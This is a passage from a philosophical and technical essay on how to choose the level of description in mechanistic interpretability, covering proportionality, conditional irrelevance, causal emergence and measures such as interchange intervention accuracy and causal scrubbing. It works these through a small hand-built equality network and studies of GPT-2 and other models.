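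This leaves red tied with the disjunction, and Blanchard breaks the tie with a principle he calls Specificity. Suppose a variable has a certain value whenever at least one of several separate conditions holds, but on this occasion changing only one particular condition by itself would have changed the outcome. It is then better to cite that condition alone. Citing the disjunction would suggest that preventing a tickle might have stopped the pecking, although nobody tickled the pigeon.

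Specificity applies only to single events. If the question is why pigeons peck in general, Blanchard thinks a list of causes is a good answer. He treats a puzzle about islands and bridges the same way. A walk that crosses every bridge once and returns to its start is impossible if at least one island has an odd number of bridges. That is a good general explanation, but for a particular set of islands, he thinks we should also say which ones have an odd number.

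Woodward's reply covers the general case. He would represent red, feeding and tickling by three variables, each with its own arrow to pecking. A blindfold disables the arrow from red but not the others, and a single merged variable can't represent that. His test for separate variables is whether every combination of their values is logically possible. Values of the same variable exclude each other. For example, a cannonball can't have a mass of both 10 and 20 kilograms.

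McDonald also holds that things that could occur together belong to different variables. The formal requirement that values exclude one another does not ensure this. The disjunction meets that requirement, because "at least one of these" excludes "none of these".

Requiring a variable to have determinate effects does not solve this problem. If the states we are grouping include whether the pigeon was tickled or fed, the coarsest variable with determinate effects is the long disjunction. We get red and non-red only if we limit the states to colours or hold everything else fixed.

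The successful replies assume we already know which features of the situation are separate. This is a fair assumption in the pigeon example, since nobody doubts that colour and tickling are separate.

### What remains of the case against proportionality

Sober and Shapiro (2012), in *Against proportionality*, reject the requirement on other grounds. They consider a semantic and a pragmatic justification for it, and argue against both from the idea that causal claims are contrastive, meaning that they name the alternatives. For example, it is true that the target's being scarlet rather than cyan caused the pigeon to peck, but false that its being scarlet rather than crimson did. We can tell which claim is true without asking whether scarlet is proportional to the pecking.

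This is a strong objection to making proportionality a condition on true causal claims. The objectors' numerical example led Woodward to drop the one-to-one match, but Blanchard is not entirely convinced that it should make us stop preferring "red" to a full list of shades. Either way, the objection does not affect comparisons of how much two true claims imply.

McDonald defends the stricter view that every cause must be proportional. Critics object that this makes ordinary claims false. We say that Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but he would also have died if he had eaten it, so it seems that only "consumed hemlock" could be the cause. McDonald replies that in ordinary conversation the only relevant alternative to drinking it is not drinking it. This keeps the ordinary claim true, but if we may choose the alternatives to suit the claim, a great many causal claims will count as proportional,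 including the one about scarlet.

### Gerrymandered variables over activations

In a network, we can't assume we know which features are separate. The variables given in advance are the units, and most useful high-level variables merge several of them. For example, B1 merges H1 and H2, which an experimenter can set independently. A strict ban on merging separate variables would therefore rule out B1 as well as the pigeon's disjunction.

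Specificity has the same effect. On the input 1, 0, 0, 0, the equality network answers 0 because the left pair differs and the right pair matches. The left pair differs whenever H1 or H2 is 1. Here only H1 is 1, so setting it to 0 would change the answer. Specificity therefore ranks "H1 was 1" above "the left pair differed" for this run, although researchers are looking for the second description.

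We can avoid this conclusion by interpreting the two units as "the first object is larger" and "the second object is larger". These cannot both be true, so the coarser description is again the better one. But this interpretation describes the units by what they represent, which is part of what the high-level model was supposed to establish.

Merging can also go badly wrong. Take the version of the network with a copying layer, L1 to L4, which holds the four input values unchanged. Let G be 1 if the layer holds one of these eight patterns, and 0 otherwise:

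0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100, 1111

These are the patterns for which the network answers 1. G therefore matches the answer one to one and covers every input, and its effects are determinate. It scores 1 on Gebharter and Eronen's measure. But the layer has only copied the input. Among both the listed and the unlisted patterns, each unit is 0 in half and 1 in the other half, so no single unit carries any information about G. The experimenter made the list by running the rest of the network, and could make one for any layer in which inputs with different answers have different activations. Blanchard's restriction does not rule out such a list, because patterns of a whole layer are mutually exclusive, just as colours are.

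G at least corresponds to something in the task, since it is D read from an early layer. If we can also choose the contrasts freely, the variable can be completely arbitrary. Suppose we read the sixteen patterns as binary numbers from 0 to 15 and let P be 1 if the number is prime. The network ordinarily answers 0 for 2 and 1 for 3, so P does not determine its ordinary answer. But suppose an operation overwrites the copying layer with 0010 if it holds a prime and with 0000 if it doesn't. The network then answers 0 for every prime and 1 for every other number, so P is perfectly proportional to the altered answer.

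The operation, not the network, sorted the numbers. But we can't dismiss the operation just because it depends on the values the layer would have held without it. Interventions on re-coded variables often do, including the useful ones that distributed alignment search finds. The problem, as with the theorem about unrestricted mappings, is that the experimenter's definitions perform the computation.

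### What has to be fixed first

Proportionality can rank descriptions of a network only after a researcher has fixed the candidate variables, the contrasts and the range of inputs. The next table shows how much the ranking depends on the contrasts and the range of inputs, even when every candidate is a variable over the same copying layer. Each row gives the coarsest description that determines the answers in question.

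| Inputs | Answers to explain | Coarsest sufficient description |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | Ordinary answer | D |
| Those whose left pair matches | Ordinary answer | B2 |
| All sixteen | Ordinary answer, and the answer with L1 and L2 set to 0 | B1, B2 |
| All sixteen | Ordinary answer, and the answer with L1 and L3 set to 0 | E1, E2 |
| All sixteen | Answer with L2, L3 and L4 set to 0 | The first object |
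| All sixteen | Answer after the operation on primes | P |

The second row describes a mistake that is easy to make in practice. If every test prompt has a matching left pair, the answer depends only on whether the right pair matches, and B2 alone seems to be the proportional cause. McDonald's paint factory has the same structure. A description that uses only B2 is right for those prompts but gives the wrong answer for every input whose left pair differs.

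The first object's identity appears in the fifth row, although the intervention only holds three units at zero. Doing so removes everything else the answer could depend on. The result shows that the first object can affect the output, but it gives no reason to think that the network usually stores the first object and later compares everything else with it.

The right level of description for a cause also depends on how finely the effect is described. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, note that proportionality identifies a cause at the right level for a given effect, and they ask which effect is at the right level for a given cause. For a language model, the effect might be the most probable next word or the exact probabilities of all possible words. With exact probabilities, even a slight change in an activation may count as a change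 in the cause, so the coarsest sufficient description of the cause could be almost as detailed as the activations themselves.

### Nested and rival descriptions again

Once a researcher has fixed these things, they can use proportionality to choose among nested descriptions. We used it this way to choose (B1, B2) over S and D when we also wanted to explain the answer after making the left pair match.

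Proportionality has more difficulty choosing between rival descriptions. In the copying layer, (B1, B2) and (E1, E2) each suit a different contrast, and including both contrasts favours neither pair. The effect is then a set of three answers: the ordinary one, the one with L1 and L2 set to 0, and the one with L1 and L3 set to 0. The coarsest description that determines all three divides the sixteen inputs into eight groups, each containing an input and the same input with its 0s and 1s exchanged. These groups determine both algorithms' variables, but neither algorithm's variables alone determine the groups, so this description is finer than either rival.

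Proportionality does better if we take the network's own later activations as the effect, because it can then choose between the rival variables. If the effect is the second layer, K1 to K4, proportionality again selects (B1, B2), and the crossed variables, E1 and E2, don't determine that layer. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 give E1 and E2 the same values, but K3 and K4 are both 0 for the first input and both 1 for the second.

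This works because the equality network has discarded everything else about the input by its second layer. Many networks don't discard this much. If every layer keeps all inputs distinct, as Sutter and colleagues prove for transformers with random weights, the coarsest description that exactly determines the next layer is the complete list of inputs, so both rivals leave out too much. To get a coarser description, the researcher has to choose which differences in the later activations to ignore. Proportionality can't guide that choice, because it ranks causes only for an effect that has already been specified.

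## Levels of explanation and the choice of grain

Researchers often decide how much detail to ignore by choosing a level of explanation. They say they want to know what a network does at the level of the algorithm, and that the exact activations belong to a lower level. Whether choosing a level determines how much detail to ignore depends on what a level is.

### Marr's levels and levels of composition

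In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for any machine that processes information, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes between them. The implementation level covers how physical parts carry out those steps. For the equality network, the computational answer would be that it computes whether two pairs agree, the algorithmic answer that it checks each pair and compares the results, and the implementation answer that it multiplies activations by certain weights on certain hardware.

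Marr's scheme separates kinds of question, but it doesn't specify how detailed an algorithm to look for. The description with (B1, B2), the one with S, and the crossed algorithm, which is a rival to both, all belong to the algorithmic level.

In physics and biology, levels are often defined by composition. Atoms make up molecules and molecules make up cells, much as units make up layers and layers make up a network. But a high-level variable need not be a larger part than the units it comes from. The directions that distributed alignment search finds are usually weighted combinations of many units in a layer, so several directions share the same units. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, points out that parts and wholes are things, whereas causes and effects are variables, such as a voltage or a mass, so a hierarchy of parts doesn't determine which variables to use. He still worries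 about variables that are spread widely across a system and match nothing we could measure or manipulate at the higher level. He suspects that a high-level cause needs some kind of coherence, but says he can't state the condition precisely.

### Conditional irrelevance

Woodward thinks that talk of levels reflects several ideas that don't always agree. One of them is deflationary, in that it doesn't require the world to come in layers. On this reading, a claim about levels reports that some details stop mattering once we fix certain other facts. Let L be a large set of low-level variables, U a much smaller set of variables built from them, and E an effect. L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given U, if three things hold:

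- Some interventions on L change E.
- Some interventions on U change E.
- Once an intervention fixes U, no further change to L that is compatible with that value of U changes E.

We would need more than 10²⁴ numbers to describe the positions and momenta of all the molecules in a gas. Yet once we fix the temperature and volume, the exact arrangement of the molecules makes almost no difference to the pressure. We can ignore such details only for certain effects. We need quantum mechanics to explain the gas's specific heat, for example.

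In the equality network, B1 and B2 are at a higher level than H1 to H4 because, once we fix whether each pair matches, the answer doesn't depend on which object in an unequal pair is larger.

An exact constructive abstraction guarantees part of this. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves that low-level states with the same translation must have the same high-level effects. Suppose two patterns of H1 and H2 both translate to B1 = 0 but lead to different answers on the same input. Setting H1 and H2 to either pattern then translates to the same high-level intervention, "set B1 to 0", for which the high-level model predicts a single answer. That prediction would be wrong for at least one pattern, so the abstraction would not be exact.

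The guarantee applies only to patterns that the map translates. For example, the map for B1 has to leave (200, 0) undefined because the network wrongly outputs 0 when the left pair differs by 200 and the right pair by 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that the map must be defined for at least every value that some input produces, so it is always defined for interchange interventions.

The guarantee also doesn't cover units that the abstraction leaves out. If we hold B1 and B2 at 1 and set K1, in the second layer, to 5, then Y is 5 and the network answers 0, although the high-level model predicts 1. The guarantee doesn't cover effects that are missing from the high-level model either. Suppose the objects have codes from 0 to 199 and the right pair matches. A left pair that differs by 1 gives Y = 0.01, and one that differs by 5 gives Y = 0.05. The network answers 0 in both cases, so the size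 of the difference affects Y but not the answer.

Conditional irrelevance doesn't rank the descriptions that satisfy it. For the ordinary answer, these include (B1, B2), S, D and also G, the arbitrary list of patterns in the copying layer that lead to the answer 1.

### Autonomy and the reductionist reply

A high-level explanation is autonomous to the extent that it accounts for an effect without information from a lower level. For example, the equations of fluid flow explain much of how water moves without mentioning molecules. Woodward (2018) made conditional irrelevance central to autonomy, and Robertson's *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (2021) builds on his work.

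Robertson argues that biology is partly autonomous from physics. Physical facts determine biological ones, but once we fix the biological facts, many physical details become irrelevant, so biologists can mostly ignore quantum mechanics. On her view, this irrelevance is a fact about the world and not a product of our limited abilities. She thinks philosophers have wrongly limited the choice to full autonomy, where the physical facts would not settle which animals exist, and merely apparent autonomy, where biologists would ignore physics only because the equations are too hard. The weights of a network have a similar status to the physical details. They determine whether anything in the network behaves like B1, but once we know that B1 and B2 describe the network, we can predict the answer without looking at the weights again.

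A reductionist can accept all this and still maintain that the finest description loses nothing. In *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, Franklin-Hall raises the worry that if explanations are good because they let us work out what would have happened under other conditions, a complete low-level account should always be better, since it covers more conditions. Similarly, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, notes that a network is already a causal model, so without a preference for simplicity it is unclear why anyone would want a highly complex abstraction of it.

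The next table compares four descriptions of the hand-built network. The third uses two directions in activation space, s = H1 + H2 and t = H3 + H4.

| Description | A question we can answer with it | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and units | What if both 0.99s in the output rule became 1? | Nothing |
| Units, with the weights fixed | What if only H1 changed? | Effects of changing the weights |
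| Directions s and t | What if s rose to 200? | How s divides between H1 and H2 |
| Algorithm with B1 and B2 | What if the left pair matched? | How much an unequal pair differs |

With the weights we can answer all four questions. For instance, if both 0.99s became 1, the network would output 1 for every input, which we couldn't work out from B1 and B2. So the reductionist is right that the full description contains the most information. But the second layer depends on the first only through s and t, so setting H1 and H2 to (200, 0) or to (150, 50) has the same effect on everything that follows. The description with s and t makes this explicit, whereas someone with only the weights still has to discover it.

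Woodward claims that conditional irrelevance makes a high-level explanation permissible, because we lose nothing by using it. He doesn't claim that a low-level explanation would be worse, which concedes a good deal to the reductionist. We use high-level explanations partly because we can't measure every molecule or solve the equations. These reasons are weaker for a neural network, where the main obstacle is that a person can't take in billions of numbers.

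There may also be no small set of variables that makes the rest irrelevant. Woodward cites a model of depression in men whose causes include genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and early loss of a parent, none of which makes the others irrelevant. The same could be true of the variables in a trained network.

### Causal economy: the most stability for the least detail

Franklin-Hall wants a stronger conclusion than Woodward's, that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. On her account, the best explanation of an event has the highest ratio of delivery to cost. An explanation has a higher cost if it rules out more ways the world might have been, and a higher delivery if the causes it cites make the event more stable.

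To measure delivery, we imagine many situations that differ slightly from the actual one and count those in which the event still happens. We then impose the cited causes on every situation and count again. The increase is the stability boost. If a ball ends up at the bottom of a bowl, it is better to say that someone placed it somewhere within the rim than to cite the exact point on the rim, because the broader description rules out much less and still makes the result very stable.

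We can try a simplified version on the equality network. Suppose the event is that the network answers 0 to the input 0, 0, 1, 0, and the alternative situations are the sixteen possible inputs. The network answers 0 to eight of them without any intervention.

| Cited cause | Inputs it rules out | Inputs answered 0 once we impose it | Boost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pattern of H1 to H4 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 0.57 |
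| B1 = 1 and B2 = 0 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 0.67 |
| D = 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| B1 = 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Causal economy ranks (B1, B2) above the exact activations, as Franklin-Hall intends. But it ranks D higher still, and D only restates the answer. She acknowledges that theories friendly to abstraction can go too far in this way, and sets the problem aside for reasons of space. In this example, her rule penalises excess detail but does not rule out a description that is too coarse to show how the network works.

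The result also depends on the range of situations. With two kinds of object, making the left pair match does not by itself raise the share of inputs answered 0, but with ten equally common kinds it would raise that share from 18% to 90%. Franklin-Hall accepts that the choice of range is partly conventional, that several grains can tie, and that how we weigh stability against detail may depend on our interests. She replies that it is still a fact about the world that some causes provide a lot of stability for little detail.

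### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel offers a different rule. *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) argues that a coarse causal model can be more informative than the most detailed one. Suppose we set a system to a state chosen uniformly at random and let it run for one step. Hoel's measure, effective information, is how much knowing the state we set reduces our uncertainty about the next state. He uses the term causal emergence for cases where a coarser description has more effective information than the finest one.

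The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, illustrates the idea with a system that has eight states. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. If we set each state with probability 1/8, the next state is state 1 with probability 7/8 and state 8 with probability 1/8. Each starting state has only one successor, so the effective information is just the uncertainty about the next state:

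7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × log₂(8) ≈ 0.17 + 0.37 ≈ 0.54 bits

We can now merge states 1 to 7 into a single state A and call the eighth state B. Each then leads to itself. If we set A and B with probability 1/2 each, knowing which one we set removes one bit of uncertainty about the next state, so merging raises the effective information from 0.54 bits to 1. In Hoel's version, each of the seven states leads at random to any of the seven, which gives the same two values, though he reports the smaller one as 0.55.

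Hoel explains the gain by writing effective information as size times effectiveness. Size is the logarithm of the number of states, and effectiveness measures how reliably different interventions have different effects. The eight states have a size of 3 bits but an effectiveness of only 0.18, because seven of them have the same effects. Merging those seven into one state reduces the size to 1 bit but raises the effectiveness to 1.

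Aaronson objects that the gain comes from a change in the weights. State 8 has a weight of 1/8 when all eight states are equally likely, but 1/2 when A and B are equally likely. If we use the same weights for both descriptions, the gain disappears.

| Weight of each of states 1 to 7 | Weight of state 8 | Eight states | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 1/14 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

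Hoel's comparison takes the 0.54 from the upper row and the 1 from the lower row. Within a row, the coarse description can never be more informative than the fine one, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out whether it belongs to A or B.

The usual defence of equal weights, which the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) repeats, is that they are the most reasonable choice when we know nothing about the inputs. But this leaves open which states to treat equally, and the eight-state example depends on that choice. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies that it would be absurd to match the weights across scales, since otherwise we would have to weight a light switch's positions by the atoms involved to measure how strongly it controls a bulb. This is a fair point about measuring the switch on its own, but it doesn't help when we compare two descriptions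 of one system, because without matched weights we credit the coarse description with the effects of a different set of interventions.

The equality network shows how arbitrary the resulting ranking can be. Suppose we measure how much information interventions on the first layer give about the answer, weighting each value of a description equally. The nine patterns that occur score 0.99 bits, (B1, B2) scores 1, S scores 0.92 and D scores 1. If we instead weight the values by how often they occur across the sixteen inputs, all four descriptions score exactly 1 bit.

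*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique of Hoel's theory, adds that the rule of maximising effective information can merge states that have different effects. In one three-state system, state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.2, and state 2 does so with probability 0.1. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits, so the rule merges them. Setting the merged state leads to state 3 with probability 0.15, an average that is true of neither original state. The merged variable therefore fails the test of conditional irrelevance. In another example, the rule merges two states if we follow the system one step at a time but keeps them separate if we look only at every second step.

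Hoel's 2025 theory no longer depends on equal weights. This fits the results in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), where many measures were higher at coarser scales under several ways of weighting interventions. The only exception was overall effective information with weights taken from the system's observed behaviour. One version of the new measure divides the information by its largest possible value for the number of states. In the eight-state example, with a weight of 1/8 on every state, the fine description scores 0.54/3, or 0.18, and the coarse one scores 0.54/1, or 0.54. The coarse description scores higher only because its divisor is smaller, since the information is the same in both. A reductionist can accept that the coarse description is more compact.

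Hoel also no longer looks for a single best grain. His 2025 theory assigns a causal contribution to each scale along a path from fine to coarse. Jansma and Hoel (*Engineering Emergence*, 2025) extend the analysis to a system's whole hierarchy of scales and classify systems as "top-heavy" or "bottom-heavy" according to where in the hierarchy most of the contribution lies.

### When two grains compete

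According to Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, explanations at the same level tend to exclude each other, while explanations at different levels need not. Lightning and a discarded match are unlikely to have both started the same bushfire, but lightning and climate change can both explain it. Not every coarser description gives us a new level of explanation in their sense. For example, dropping decimal places from a measurement makes the description coarser but teaches us nothing new about the system.

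Descriptions at different grains address different questions when they explain different effects. In the *Causal Emergence* critique's example of a penalty kick, a goalkeeper needs only a coarse description of the kick to predict whether the ball will go left or right, but may need a very precise one to predict exactly where it will hit the goal. Similarly, (B1, B2) explains the equality network's answer, while s and t also explain the size of Y.

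If two true descriptions concern the same effect, alternatives and range of inputs, the only question is which explains better, and it is reasonable to choose the more economical one. But if two descriptions make different predictions about the same intervention, at least one is wrong, and economy can't make up for the error. For example, if someone extended B1 = 0 to cover (200, 0), the algorithm would wrongly predict the answer 1 when the right pair differs by 1, while s and t correctly predict 0.

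The two rival algorithms for the network with a copying layer have the same grain, since B1 and B2 have two values each, and so do E1 and E2. Both pairs determine the network's ordinary answer, and they receive the same scores for causal economy and effective information, so neither rule distinguishes between the algorithms.

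## When the fit is only approximate

The nested descriptions of the hand-built equality network fit it exactly, at least for a stated set of inputs. Descriptions of trained networks rarely fit exactly, so researchers have to decide how to measure the error and how much of it they can accept.

### Worst case and average

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue that high-level models in science usually only approximate the systems they describe. Their example is a climate model that groups wind patterns over the Pacific into a few states and sea temperatures into a few others. One of the temperature states matches what climate scientists call El Niño, but the model's predictions are only roughly right.

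To measure the error, they choose a distance d between settings of the high-level variables. In the notation used earlier, M is an approximate abstraction of N, with error at most α, if

d(τ(Run(N, i)), Run(M, ω(i))) ≤ α

for every intervention i under consideration, including the choice of input. The two routes to the high-level result may now end in different places, but never further apart than α. If α is 0, the abstraction is exact.

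This is a worst-case measure, so a single bad intervention can produce a poor score. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a more flexible definition, in which the researcher chooses a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a statistic to summarise the results. IIA is the special case that scores each output as right or wrong and takes the average.

The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose the objects in the equality task have codes from 0 to 200. The hand-built network fails when one pair differs by 200 and the other by 1, as in the earlier example of 200, 0, 1, 0. This happens for only 1,600 of the 1,632,240,801 possible inputs, and the same share of swaps fails, so the IIA is about 0.999999. But if a wrong answer counts as a distance of 1, the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible.

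The better measure depends on what the description is for. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that safety may require a perfectly faithful description for some inputs, while errors on others matter less. Beckers and colleagues point out that we often use an abstraction because it lets us ignore rare cases. For example, someone could in principle bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but an ordinary heater with a fan won't do that. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define a measure that weights each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention by how likely it is.

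### What an average hides

An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing what an irrelevant site would score. Swaps at such a site have no effect, so the network gives its usual answer to the base input. If that answer is correct, it agrees with the high-level model whenever that model predicts no change. If the model predicts no change for 70% of the test swaps, an irrelevant site scores 0.70.

In the equality task with two kinds of object, base and source have the same value of B1 half the time, so an irrelevant site scores 0.50. With ten equally common kinds, each pair matches only a tenth of the time. Base and source then have the same value of B1 in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of cases, so an irrelevant site scores 0.82. If another site scores 0.90 and passes every swap that should change nothing, it passes only 0.08/0.18, or 44%, of the swaps that should change the answer. Researchers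 can avoid hiding these failures in a high overall score by reporting the two kinds of swap separately.

An average also doesn't show where the failures are. Suppose two high-level models both score 0.90. The first fails on a tenth of the swaps, scattered without any pattern. The second fails on every swap whose base belongs to a particular tenth of the inputs, and on no others. The second model predicts the outputs perfectly when the base is among the other nine tenths of the inputs, while the first has no comparable group of inputs on which it is reliable.

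### Dividing up the inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether a description that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They used distributed alignment search to look in each layer for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total.

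They could find all three separate numbers up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. Between those layers, two partial descriptions fitted better than the others, one using the sum of the first two numbers and one using the third number alone, but neither fitted perfectly. The total fitted in every layer, but only trivially, as D does in the equality network.

Pîslar and colleagues address this with a combined model, which assigns each input to one of several high-level models and uses only that model's variables for that input. For example, the network may already have added the first two numbers on some inputs while still holding them separately on others. Inputs that fit none of the informative models are assigned to the trivial one. They define the strength of the hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to informative models, and they measure its faithfulness with IIA. Requiring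 higher faithfulness usually reduces the share of inputs that informative models cover.

To divide the inputs, they test swaps between all pairs in both directions. For each high-level model, they rank the inputs by how well each one swaps with the others, then build a group by adding inputs from the top of the ranking as long as the average stays above a chosen threshold. They keep the largest group and repeat the procedure on the remaining inputs.

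In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones at thresholds of 0.9 and above, but had no advantage at 0.8. A second task had 64 logical formulas as inputs. When no failed swaps were allowed, no single model covered more than about half of the formulas, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

These gains come partly from the procedure itself, which chooses the groups using the same swaps it scores and tests each high-level model only on swaps within its own group. If every input had its own group, the only swaps left would be between an input and itself. Those swaps change nothing, so any high-level model that solves the task would fit perfectly. A division of the inputs is informative only if there are few groups and we can tell in advance which group a new input belongs to.

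In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) add a check of this kind. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate site, and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

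They tried this on a GPT-2 small model trained to compute "(a and b) or c", where a, b and c each say whether two symbols match or differ. They deliberately began with a crude high-level model that stores only the final answer. This model scored about 0.78 at one early site. The inputs fell into two buckets, depending on whether "a and b" was true, which suggested that the site held only c.

Suppose a, b and c are each true half the time and the site stores only c. A swap then combines the source's c with the base's "a and b", and the result matches the source's answer for about 81% of random pairs, close to the reported score. A site with no effect would score 53%. A site can therefore get a fairly high IIA under the hypothesis that it stores the answer, even if it stores something else.

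Li and colleagues then added "a and b" as a variable, found a site where it fitted almost perfectly, and repeated the procedure to find a. The formula "(a or c) and (b or c)" always gives the same answers as the original formula but never computes "a and b", so they conclude that the network uses the original. This is useful evidence for choosing between rival descriptions, but searching for "a or c" and "b or c" would be a more direct test.

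In another experiment, the language model Gemma 2 read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The high-level model, which stored the position of the relevant statement, fit well for the first three positions and the last one but badly for those in between. Earlier researchers had found this by examining each position separately, whereas the bucketing procedure recovered it from the pattern of successful swaps. The IIA within the well-explained bucket was 90% when a classifier picked the inputs by position, and 98% when it used features extracted from the network's activations. For comparison, an irrelevant site would score only about 25% in a bucket of four equally common positions.

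The third experiment is less convincing. Li and colleagues searched a Llama model for a site that holds the language spoken in a city. The site they found had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities. They conclude that the site separates a few major languages without representing language in general. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a site with no effect would also score well there. It would produce the same buckets and score 14.3% overall if about one in seven pairs of cities shared a language. The logic task has a similar problem in the bucket where "a and b" is true, because the answer there is always true.

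### How reliable a score is

Researchers often watch a score while the tests are running and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often someone checks the score. The researcher first specifies how to sample inputs and interventions. For each possible value of the true score, an imaginary gambler then bets against that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by twenty. The method rules out any value whose gambler does so, and the remaining values form a 95% confidence interval.

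Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, after reducing one of its layers from 512 units to 256 in several ways. Each test took two images and swapped each remaining unit's value with a fixed probability. Fidelity is the share of tests in which the original and reduced networks gave the same digit.

| How the layer was reduced | Fidelity, swap probability 0.1 | Fidelity, swap probability 0.5 |
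|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units by learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

With a swap probability of 0.1, the new method needed 64 tests to certify that the best of these networks had a fidelity of at least 0.90. A simpler method, which doesn't account for how little the results vary, needed 1,141. With a swap probability of 0.5, none of the reduced networks could be certified at that level, so a fidelity score can't be interpreted without knowing which interventions were used to measure it.

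Random tests are also a poor way to find rare failures. For the equality network with codes up to 200, we would need about three million random swaps to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Asiaee's method lets researchers concentrate on suspected failures, then reweights the results so that the estimate still applies to the original mix of interventions.

A certified score isn't enough to choose between several successful descriptions. Asiaee also tested five circuits in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, the task with Juana and Kristi. The circuits contained between 3 and 13 attention heads, the components that move information between words. The method could certify that all five restored at least 95% of the original behaviour on average. As Asiaee acknowledges, the method makes the estimate of a score reliable, but it can't establish that the score measures the right thing.

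### Where causal scrubbing disagrees

Different intervention tests can also disagree about whether a hypothesis fits at all. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, makes only changes that shouldn't matter if the hypothesis is true. It replaces the value of each part of the network with the value that part has on another input where the corresponding high-level variable is the same. Parts that play no role in the hypothesis can take their values from any input. The hypothesis passes if the network performs as well as before.

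Some false hypotheses pass this test but fail interchange tests. Suppose someone claims that H1 and H2 in the equality network store the entire input, that H3 and H4 store it too, and that the later layers run the crossed algorithm, reading the first and third objects from H1 and H2 and the second and fourth from H3 and H4. Because no two different inputs match on the entire input, scrubbing never changes a value, and the hypothesis passes.

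An interchange test does swap in different values. With the base 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source 0, 1, 0, 0, swapping H1 and H2 makes the network answer 0, because it now treats the left pair as different. The hypothesis predicts 1, since the first object still equals the third and the second still equals the fourth. Across all 256 combinations of base and source, exactly half of the swaps fail.

Scrubbing can also reject a hypothesis that passes every interchange test. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe the method as intervening on every connection in the network, so H1 and H2 can take their values from different inputs. If the left pair differs, H1 might come from an input that starts 0, 1, where H1 is 0, and H2 from one that starts 1, 0, where H2 is 0. Both inputs have the right value of B1, but the network now treats the left pair as matching. Scrubbing therefore rejects the claim that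 H1 and H2 together hold B1, even though all 256 interchange interventions supported it. The claim passes if the researcher treats H1 and H2 as a single part. A hypothesis may therefore fail scrubbing because of how the researcher divided up the network, rather than because of the algorithm it proposes.

### A simple model that makes one mistake

When a description fits only approximately, we can usually patch it to fit better. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that the algorithm with B1 and B2 describes correctly except for one pair of unlike objects. On that pair, the network enters the state it normally enters when the right-hand pair matches, and gives the wrong answer. We can write a patched algorithm in which B2 is also 1 for this one pair. The patched algorithm fits perfectly, so strictly speaking the network implements it and not the simple one.

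Whether the network has misrepresented the two objects as the same depends on which algorithm we use to describe it. Under the simple algorithm, the state represents sameness, so the network has misrepresented these objects, which are not the same, and this explains its wrong answer. Under the patched algorithm, the state represents "the same, or this particular pair", which is true of the objects, so the network has not misrepresented anything. Anyone who calls the error a misrepresentation, as seems natural, must therefore prefer the less accurate algorithm.

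The choice matters because, on many philosophical accounts, a state can't represent anything unless it could also misrepresent. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest some reasons to prefer the simple algorithm. A larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and correct it, which would make the simple algorithm the standard for the network's behavior. The simple algorithm might also better predict what the network will do on new inputs.

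A critic can reply that this leaves out part of what the network does. The weights produce the wrong answer in the same way as they produce the right ones, so it is unclear why the algorithm should include only the right ones. Interventional fit can't justify choosing the simple algorithm over the patched one, which fits at least as well. A preference for coarser descriptions doesn't help either, since B2 has two values in both algorithms. The wrong answer is an error relative to the task, but we can't infer from this which intermediate steps the network was supposed to take.

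The critic is right that the simple algorithm is false for the exceptional pair. Anyone who needs to know what the network does on that pair should use the patched algorithm. But an idealisation can still be justified if we know when it fails and why. Physicists use the ideal gas law although real molecules take up space and attract each other, because they know these effects matter little at low pressures and high temperatures.

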